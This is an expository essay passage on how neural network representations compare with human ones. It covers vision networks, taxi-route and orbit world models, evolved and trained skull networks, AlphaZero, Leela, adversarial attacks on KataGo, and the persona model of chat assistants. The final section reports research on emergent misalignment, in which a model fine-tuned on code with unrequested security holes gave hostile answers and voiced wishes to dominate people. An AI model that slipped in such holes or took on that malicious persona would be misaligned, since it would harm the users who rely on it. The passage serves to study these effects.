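The same kinds of network also contain features familiar from neuroscience. From 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied individual units in InceptionV1 (the GoogLeNet of the texture test). Some units respond to curves at a particular orientation, and respond less as the curve turns away from it. The weights show that these curve detectors receive positive input from units that detect short lines along the curve, and negative input from units that detect lines at the wrong angles. The researchers tested this account by setting weights by hand to match it, and this produced working curve detectors. They found similar units in several other networks. The visual cortex of monkeys also contains cells that respond most strongly to curved contours.

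High-low frequency detectors are a less obvious case. These units respond when one side of a small region contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. This contrast is a useful sign of an object's edge, because a camera focused on an object blurs the background. The OpenAI researchers described these units in networks first. In 2023, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported cells in the primary visual cortex of mice that appear to detect the same kind of boundary.

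People can interpret both the curve detectors and the high-low frequency detectors, and both are good evidence that training can lead networks to representations that brains also use. The evidence covers only early steps in visual processing, and for the high-low frequency detectors it comes from mice. Although GoogLeNet has units that detect curves, it classified images by texture rather than shape more than two-thirds of the time.

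### Predicting brain responses

Networks trained to label photographs also predicted activity in the parts of the primate brain that recognise objects better than any other available model. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks mainly by how well their activations predict the responses of brain cells to the same pictures. Shared representations are an obvious possible explanation for this success, since nobody trained the networks to resemble brains.

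However, high scores have not reliably indicated human-like behaviour. CORnet-S is modelled on the brain, and its makers described it as the best current model of this part of the brain. In *Beyond accuracy*, its κ with people was 0.066, slightly below ResNet-50's, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Feather and colleagues tested the two networks then ranked highest on a Brain-Score benchmark, and people could not recognise those networks' late metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the researchers found no statistically significant relation between how well a network predicted brain responses and how recognisable its metamers were.

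Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), explain how a network could predict brain activity well without working like a brain. The properties of objects in natural photographs are correlated. Things shaped like elephants usually have elephant skin, so network units that respond to the skin can predict the activity of brain cells that respond to the shape. A good prediction therefore does not show which property either system uses. They recommend experiments like those in psychology, which vary one property while holding the others fixed, and they list many findings about human vision that networks failed to reproduce.

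Other vision scientists replied that the failure of particular networks does not count against networks in general, because researchers can build different theories of vision as different networks and test them. That is a good reason to continue the research programme, but it doesn't justify inferring a shared algorithm from a high prediction score. The results for CORnet-S support Bowers and colleagues on that point.

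### Whether networks converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of the world. If brains approach it too, more capable networks should represent things more as people do.

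Their main measure compares neighbours. For each input x, take the k other inputs whose activations are most similar to those for x in network A, and do the same in network B. Call the two sets N_A(x) and N_B(x). Then

alignment = the average over x of (number of inputs in both sets) / k.

If two networks both place a picture of a beach nearest to pictures of harbours and islands, they score highly for that picture, even if their individual units respond differently. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 out of 1. Huh and colleagues found that alignment between vision and language models rose with the language model's ability, but reached only about 0.16. They left open whether that score indicates strong agreement with some noise or a large remaining difference.

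In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues dispute how much of the trend is real. They identify two ways in which bigger networks can score higher without being more alike. Some measures give higher values for wider layers even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores obtained after shuffling which inputs corresponded. The trend then largely disappeared for measures of the overall arrangement of inputs, but remained for measures of close neighbours. So capable networks increasingly place the same inputs near each other, such as beaches and harbours, but there is little evidence that they place dissimilar inputs, such as beaches and bicycles, at similar distances.

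Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best match over layers can itself remove the wider trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that any claim about convergence depends on the inputs used and on what counts as the same representation.

Even firm evidence that networks converge with one another would not settle how they compare with people. The CNNs in *Beyond accuracy*, which had learned from the same photographs for the same purpose, made very similar errors to one another, but those errors were unlike people's.

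### Training on human judgments of similarity

If networks don't arrive at human-like representations by themselves, researchers can train them to. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did so in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. They began with a large set of human choices about which of three pictures was the odd one out. Existing networks often capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, but do less well with broad ones, such as living things versus objects.

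The researchers first adjusted one network's representations to fit the human choices. They then used it to predict which picture people would choose in many new sets of three. They trained other networks on these predictions, which gave them far more examples than they could have collected from people. They also collected new human judgments, on distinctions ranging from fine to broad, as a test.

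After this training, the networks' choices agreed better with people's, especially on broad distinctions, and the networks were more often uncertain about the same sets of pictures as people. They also improved at tasks unrelated to picking the odd one out, learning new categories from fewer examples and handling unusual photographs better.

The retrained networks agree more closely with human choices partly because they were trained to, so this agreement is weak evidence about the steps they use. Their better performance on other tasks is more informative, because it suggests that the human arrangement of categories is useful for recognition in general. But a network could adopt that arrangement and remain sensitive to patterns people cannot see, just as training on repainted photographs changed the preference for texture but left the metamers unrecognisable. Adversarial examples and metamers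 made for the retrained networks would show how far the change extends.

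## Taxi routes and an evolved picture: correct output from disordered internals

A network that gives taxi directions is easier to check than one that produces a picture of a cat, because its turns can be compared with a street map instead of relying on people's judgment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to test whether giving correct directions means that a network has learned the city's layout.

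The researchers started with the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, one for each move. One training set contained the shortest routes, another contained the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks through the streets. They trained transformers to predict the next direction without giving them the map.

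The networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. Probes could identify the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activations in more than 90% of cases.

### Two routes to the same corner

A model's ability to choose legal next turns is weak evidence that it has learned a good map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random can make an illegal move only when a column is full. No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the possible positions, so the program would score almost perfectly on a test of legal moves without keeping track of the board.

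Checking longer continuations is a harder test than checking only the next turn. Suppose one taxi goes east and then north, another goes north and then east, and both arrive at the same corner, bound for the same destination. Any route open to one taxi from there is open to the other. If the network accepts "north, east" as a continuation of the first route but rejects it after the second, it has failed to treat the corner as one place, even if the next turn it predicts is legal both times.

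Let L(s) be the set of continuations that the network accepts after route s, meaning that it gives each turn a probability above 1%. If routes s₁ and s₂ reach the same corner with the same destination, a network with a coherent map should satisfy

L(s₁) = L(s₂).

Vafa and colleagues call this test sequence compression. Their other test, sequence distinction, uses routes that end at different corners. Suppose a corner one block away also has streets leading north and east, but a driver who goes north from there cannot then turn east. The two corners have the same legal next turns, so distinguishing them requires looking two turns ahead.

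The network trained on shortest routes passed the compression test for 10% of corners and destinations, and found 20% of the continuations that distinguish different corners. The network trained on random walks scored 50% and nearly 100% on the same tests. The distinction test is a little unfair to the shortest-route network, because a network trained on shortest routes should give legal but roundabout turns a low probability. The compression test doesn't have this problem, because the shortest way onward from a corner is the same however the taxi got there.

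Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk network. Their method used real streets and added false ones only when a route required them. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a check, they added random errors to legal routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

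Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the network's choices with other legal turns. A driver who knew the streets would plan a new route from the new corner. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's routes were valid. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the figure fell to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. For the random-walk network, 97% of routes were valid even when half its turns were random detours, and 74% were valid when three-quarters were.

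### A sound map, badly used

Vafa and colleagues inferred from these outputs that the networks' maps were incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a faithful map.

The researchers averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection to get a pattern for each one. These patterns identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used them, the researchers started with a taxi one move from its destination. They subtracted the pattern for its intersection from the activations and added the pattern for a different intersection, also one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8% of the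 time when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

They also found streets. When they supplied the pattern for a corner and then a turn, the pattern for the correct next corner grew the most on 77% of streets. A separate pattern represented the direction of the destination. Holding it at north made the taxi head north. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal, but the taxi had trouble reaching distant destinations.

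The network's errors came largely from confusing one intersection with another. It stores more than 4,500 intersection patterns in a space of far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This hardly ever happened in training but was much more common in long test rides and forced detours. The check with random errors therefore couldn't rule out a sound map, because it spread errors evenly, while the network's own errors clustered in difficult rides.

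Beckmann and colleagues also questioned the compression test. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same corner and could read the correct corner from the network after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The test samples 30 continuations for each pair, and a single mismatch fails the pair. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of a mismatch, about half the pairs would fail.

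This is strong evidence that the random-walk network has a map and uses it, but it only partly explains the network's failures. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct corner, success with forced detours rose only from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. In the network trained on shortest routes, only 13% of intersections were readable to the same standard, and in the one trained on altered street lengths, only 17% were. The earlier probes did better partly because they were scored by ride, so busy corners counted for more. "Disordered" fairly describes those two networks, but the random-walk network is much more orderly inside than its outputs suggested.

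Changes to training can help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next direction, and reports a compression score of 0.71 and a more accurate reconstructed map. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), predicting several tokens at once also improved compression but made the network slightly worse at telling different situations apart. But no method can guarantee a perfect result. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 1967 theorem that examples alone are not enough to learn exactly which sequences are legal, even for quite simple sets of rules.

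### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

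They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further on a small number of true forces and asked it to predict the rest. Force is a simple function of masses and distances, so a network that already represented those should need few examples, but this network predicted forces badly.

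The researchers next used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

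One could object that a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a model can't infer the force on the planet from its positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two true force values from each test orbit, which left distance as the only variable. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a nonsensical law.

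So the network probably doesn't predict orbits by Newton's method, but the experiments don't establish which method it uses. If it fits ellipses, its method still resembles a human one, Kepler's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why the network failed, describes gravitational forces as missing from its internal representations. That goes further than the evidence, since Vafa and colleagues tested the network's predictions after further training, not its activations. As the taxi network shows, a representation can be present but poorly used.

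Their experiments with the board game Othello give a better idea of what prediction encourages. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them to reproduce the board. The networks often got the board wrong but still produced one that allowed the same next moves. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network's patterns were most alike for corners with the same legal turns. Confusing two such corners often does no immediate harm. A network trained to predict the next move is rewarded first for knowing which moves are possible now, and for knowing the full situation only where the extra detail affects later moves.

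### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare networks that produce the same outputs but have very different internals. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Running the network on every pixel produces one picture, which is a complete record of its outputs for those inputs.

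One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose favourites, and the site altered the networks behind them to make the next 15. Visitors could continue from one another's work, with no fixed target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

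Each unit also has an activation at every pixel, so the researchers could display it as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

Changing one weight at a time shows the difference between the networks. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning. Pairs of networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. For example, one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side. The researchers chose the printed examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but they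 also published all the others.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in separate pieces. It is entangled because things that ought to vary independently affect each other. The opposite is a unified, factored representation. Two formulas illustrate fracture:

y = w|x|

y = a·g(x) + b·g(−x)

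Here g is the pizza network's fixed function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With w, a and b all equal to 1, the formulas agree for every x. But raising w to 1.5 makes the graph steeper on both sides, while raising a to 1.5 affects only the right. If a new training example requires an answer of 3 at x = 2, adjusting w to fit it also changes the answer at −2 to 3, whereas adjusting a leaves that answer at 2. The first formula generalises better if the new pattern is symmetrical, and worse if only the right side has changed.

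The trained network might also contain a tidy representation spread across many units and so not visible in any one of them. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by recombining the units' activity along its main directions of variation, and found only slightly more order. When they changed weights in random combinations, the evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, but the trained one did not.

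### From one picture to large models

Kumar and colleagues propose that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. They suggest that large models may be full of them, and that this may limit how well the models generalise, create and keep learning. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

The skull is a poor guide to how common the problem is in large models. A network that only ever has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing symmetry. A language model is trained on addition in many contexts and has limited capacity for separate methods, so it has more to gain from reusing one. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might unify a representation, and suggest training networks on many skulls to test this.

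The comparison is also biased in favour of the evolved network. Picbreeder made new pictures by altering networks, so a network whose picture changed in orderly ways when its weights were altered was more likely to have attractive descendants. Gradient descent did not select for this property. The evolved skull shows that a tidy solution exists and that training missed it, but not that training would miss tidy solutions to larger problems.

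The evidence about large models comes mostly from uneven performance. GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but in all three attempts it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the underlying fracture may remain even when the errors disappear, as it does in the skull. But errors that depend on context can also come from a sound representation used badly. Kumar and colleagues also cite the incoherent taxi maps as a possible sign of fracture, but Beckmann and colleagues have since found a different explanation for the random-walk network.

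Their citation of Nikankin and colleagues' work on arithmetic heuristics is stronger, because those researchers examined individual units. But unfamiliar internals need not be fractured, since the networks that add by rotating around circles use one method for every sum.

A later paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), tests one of the predicted consequences. It uses pairs of evolved and trained networks to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one, and concludes that unified, factored representations resist forgetting. This supports the claim that internal organisation matters for learning, though again only in networks that draw pictures.

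### Where the differences appear

The taxi networks matched the street map over ordinary rides, but the claim that they had learned to navigate Manhattan was false at the computational level. Anyone could have discovered this from their outputs alone, by asking for a long route or forcing a detour.

No such test can distinguish the two skull networks on the pixels where they were compared. Their outputs there match for practical purposes, though *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which builds on the work, describes the corresponding butterfly pictures as nearly identical. The networks differ at the algorithmic level, and the difference affects their outputs only when someone changes the weights, directly or through more training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. The orbit network resembles the trained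 skull network in this respect, since it predicted positions almost perfectly but failed when it had to learn about forces.

Developers often train large models further after testing them. Two models with the same scores could respond very differently to the same additional training, so developers need to retest them afterwards.

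## Chess and Go engines: concepts people did not have but could learn

The taxi and skull networks did things people can already do. The best chess and Go programs play far better than any person, and some learned without seeing a human game. They are therefore a harder test of whether people can understand an algorithm unlike their own thinking.

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, along with a value that predicts the game's result. A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore continuations before the program moves. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selects and the results of the games.

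### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They defined a concept as any formula that assigns a number to a position. Many of their formulas came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates positions using hand-written rules about things like threats, king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks, where one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once.

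For each concept, they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A probe predicts the concept's value from the 16,384 activations in one layer:

predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

A penalty kept most of the weights w at zero, so the probe had little capacity to work out the concept by itself. The researchers scored each probe on new positions by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. They repeated this for every layer and for many saved copies of the network from a million-step training run. As controls, they trained some probes to predict the concept from the raw description of the board, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

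Stockfish's overall score was hard to predict from the network before step 16,000, but by step 64,000 it could be predicted with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts began to appear around step 32,000, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network computes some consequences of the opponent's next move without search.

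McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value output from the number of pieces on each side. The weight for each type of piece settled close to the value that beginners learn. Material (the value of the pieces) began to matter at about training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility at about step 32,000 or later. Before he saw these measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between successive versions of the network. He thought that it had first learned what pieces are worth and then how to judge an attack on the king.

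The overlap is incomplete. Probes did badly on many concepts that involve pawns. AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from those of human players. In the earliest recorded human games, nearly all players began by advancing the king's pawn, and players took up other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and discarded most of them.

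A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses a concept, and it may be detecting something else that is correlated with the concept. For example, in all 12 of the extreme cases where the Stockfish probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will deal with it, but it matters more for AlphaZero's network to account for it. The probe was therefore partly measuring something other than Stockfish's score. McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on the network to test which concepts affect its moves. Their human baseline was also a set of formulas in a chess engine, which is not the same as how a grandmaster thinks.

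### Looking ahead inside Leela

Good chess players say they look ahead, thinking "if I go there, she takes, and then I give checkmate." A network might do this internally, or it might just recognise promising patterns in the current position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, with the program's external search switched off. The network then chooses each move in a single pass, and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

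The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a smaller version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela is a transformer that treats each square as a token, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time. They altered each position slightly so that a different move was best, then copied the network's activity at one square from the altered position into the original.

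If Leela looks ahead, activity at h4 should affect its decision to play g6, and it did. Across the puzzles, replacing layer 10's activity at the square of the third move (counting both players' moves) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

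One component of the attention mechanism often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the component's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

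These interventions are better evidence about the algorithm than the AlphaZero probes, because they show that Leela uses its representation of a future move. In outline, what Leela does resembles the procedure players report. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they do not know whether the network compares alternatives, as a person would. They also selected hard tactical positions, and their results were stronger for puzzles in which the opponent captures on the square of the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network. If so, finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict its move.

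### Finding concepts without labels

Probes and interventions of this kind can find only what researchers already know how to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people did not have. They represented each concept as a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. Nobody could label examples of an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's search instead.

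For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and inferior lines. If a concept is the reason for the preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line and an inferior one. The researchers looked for weights that satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

where T is the length of the line and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a layer had three activations, which were (5, 2, 1) on the preferred line and (3, 2, 4) on the other. Weights of (1, 0, 0) would give 5 and 3, which satisfies the condition, while (0, 0, 1) would give 1 and 4, which does not. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

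The researchers preferred the solution whose weights had the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the inequalities, so a useful search has to exclude that solution. They also used inferior lines that branch off at later moves, which leaves fewer accidental solutions.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint of the work, tested the method on known strategic themes. The inequalities held for about 92% of new examples. Strengthening a theme's pattern in the network's activations also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, so these patterns affected its moves.

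### Selecting for novelty and teachability

Schut and colleagues took their candidates from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the network learned late. They then ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. For each candidate they calculated

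novelty = error in rebuilding v from human-game directions − error in rebuilding v from AlphaZero-game directions.

They kept the candidate only if this was positive however many directions they used.

The test is less strict than "absent from human games" suggests, because a concept can pass if AlphaZero's games merely express it better, and grandmasters may know ideas that they seldom play. The concepts also often combined familiar ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, allowing a queen sacrifice several moves later. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but a grandmaster who saw the position chose a more natural bishop move.

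To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose one that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students learned the concept faster this way than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. In the examples they report, 50 passes through a small set of positions brought a student to a level that self-play training took at least 10,000 steps to reach.

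This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%. The grandmasters therefore saw a small set of concepts that the researchers had selected partly because another learner could acquire them. The rejected concepts were not necessarily impossible for people to learn, since some were already familiar to people and others applied to only a single position.

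### Four grandmasters before and after

The four participants were Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of world championship titles, according to Schut and colleagues. They first attempted puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally attempted new ones. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

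All four players improved. Their anonymized scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, 4 to 7 out of 12, 3 to 5 out of 12, and 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% of the new puzzles afterwards. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls, all in whole numbers and with that average, would give a standard error of at least about 0.3. If we ignore the ties and assume rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises out of ten would occur about 5.5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the researchers are right to call it a proof of concept.

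No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions, a control used with the student networks, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect unusual moves. The researchers consider this possible but less likely for players who already search routinely for surprising ideas. Differences in puzzle difficulty could also have affected the scores, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random.

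The grandmasters' comments suggest that they learned more than a general taste for odd moves. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, one grandmaster explained how a queen move stopped an enemy knight and prepared a pawn advance that the player called "not natural". The same player's score on that concept rose from zero to two out of four. On another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found the right move in the first phase but failed to find the right move in a new position after training.

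People can therefore probably learn to use some ideas that were not part of human play, so an idea doesn't have to start out human-like to be intelligible. But the grandmasters learned from examples and never received a description of a concept, so their learning doesn't show that anyone has a legible account of one. The researchers warn that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. A player might also find AlphaZero's move by reasoning differently from AlphaZero. The modular addition algorithm remains a clearer example of one that is legible without being human-like.

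Schut and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that some of AlphaZero's choices differ from people's because its task is different. AlphaZero trained against itself, so it looks for the best move against an equally strong opponent with the same information. A person in a drawn position may prefer a complicated move that gives a human opponent more chances to go wrong. People also simplify winning positions to save time and avoid mistakes, while AlphaZero had no reason to win quickly. If this explanation is right, some of the differences lie at the computational level, and a grandmaster could understand AlphaZero's move and still sensibly play another.

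Nobody knows how much of a network's knowledge people could learn in this way, which matters for safety proposals that depend on translating a superhuman model's knowledge. Thirteen preselected concepts cannot provide an estimate. The method also misses concepts that are not simple weighted sums of activations, and the participants were among the best learners available.

### The rings that KataGo could not see

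A program can beat every human player without having mastered the basics. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

The researchers trained an attacker by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read its weights. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked mainly when KataGo played with little or no search. The researchers blocked the attack with a rule against passing while the result could still change.

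The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected program, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring because KataGo didn't protect it in time. The attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games against a protected KataGo that used 4,096 steps of search per move, which the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of games against an unprotected KataGo that used ten million steps per move.

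The attacker was a poor Go player that even amateurs could beat. Yet human experts learned its strategy and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Here too people learned something from a machine, in this case a weakness of another machine.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then adapted an earlier attacker, which won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added examples from that attack too, but another attacker, using a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. The lower win rates suggest that the training made attacks harder, but it had not removed the weakness by May 2024. People could easily handle the rings in all these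 attacks.

KataGo's strength in ordinary games therefore did not show that it could reliably judge whether a group of stones was safe. As with adversarial images, an opponent that searched for errors found them, although this opponent could make only legal moves.

The same problem affects attempts to read concepts from a network. McGrath and colleagues tested their chess probes on positions from human games. A similar probe for "this group is safe" in KataGo might score very well on ordinary games without revealing the network's failure on rings, because ordinary games would contain few of them. To find such a failure, researchers would need to test the concept on positions an opponent had chosen to break it, or understand how the network computes it.

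## Chat assistants: a human-like character and the network that produces it

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, but a chat assistant learns from human writing first, and it often seems like a person. It may apologise, make jokes and express frustration. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), offers an explanation that distinguishes the network from a character it portrays, called the Assistant. The paper argues that it makes sense to describe the character in human psychological terms, even if it is a mistake to describe the network that way.

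Developers train an assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to predict text of all kinds. Much of this text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some model of what they know and want. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to account for the fact that David wants the job and Linda doesn't know it. Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for any character that a network can portray. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

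In post-training, developers adjust the network's weights to favour helpful, accurate and harmless replies in conversations between a user and the Assistant. According to the persona selection model, this stage mainly selects and refines one of the personas the network could already portray.

### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. After pre-training, the network in effect gives a probability to each of many possible characters. If training then rewards the reply y to the message x, the characters who would be likely to give that reply gain probability:

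new probability of a character ∝ old probability × P(y | x, character)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the Assistant's character could be a careful programmer (90% probability), a careless one (9%) or a malicious one (1%). Training then rewards the Assistant for adding a security hole that nobody asked for. If the careful programmer would do this 0.1% of the time, the careless one 5% and the malicious one 50%, their probabilities become 9%, 43% and 48%. This shift affects more than code, because a malicious programmer would probably also give malicious advice about other things.

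In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect of this kind after training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't requested. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including wishes to dominate people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona selection model explains this too, because all three programmers might comply with such a request, so their probabilities would hardly change.

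Other experiments fit the same pattern. A model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example saying that the United States had 38 states. Researchers trained another model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, without showing it any German replies. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German.

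One reader of the essay objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, the reader argued, so the theory would also have fit a model that stayed harmless after training on insecure code. A co-author replied that the security holes looked too blatant to be accidents, estimating that about a sixth of the examples gave every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason. The co-author added that the theory predicts more malice than before training but doesn't require malice to become common.

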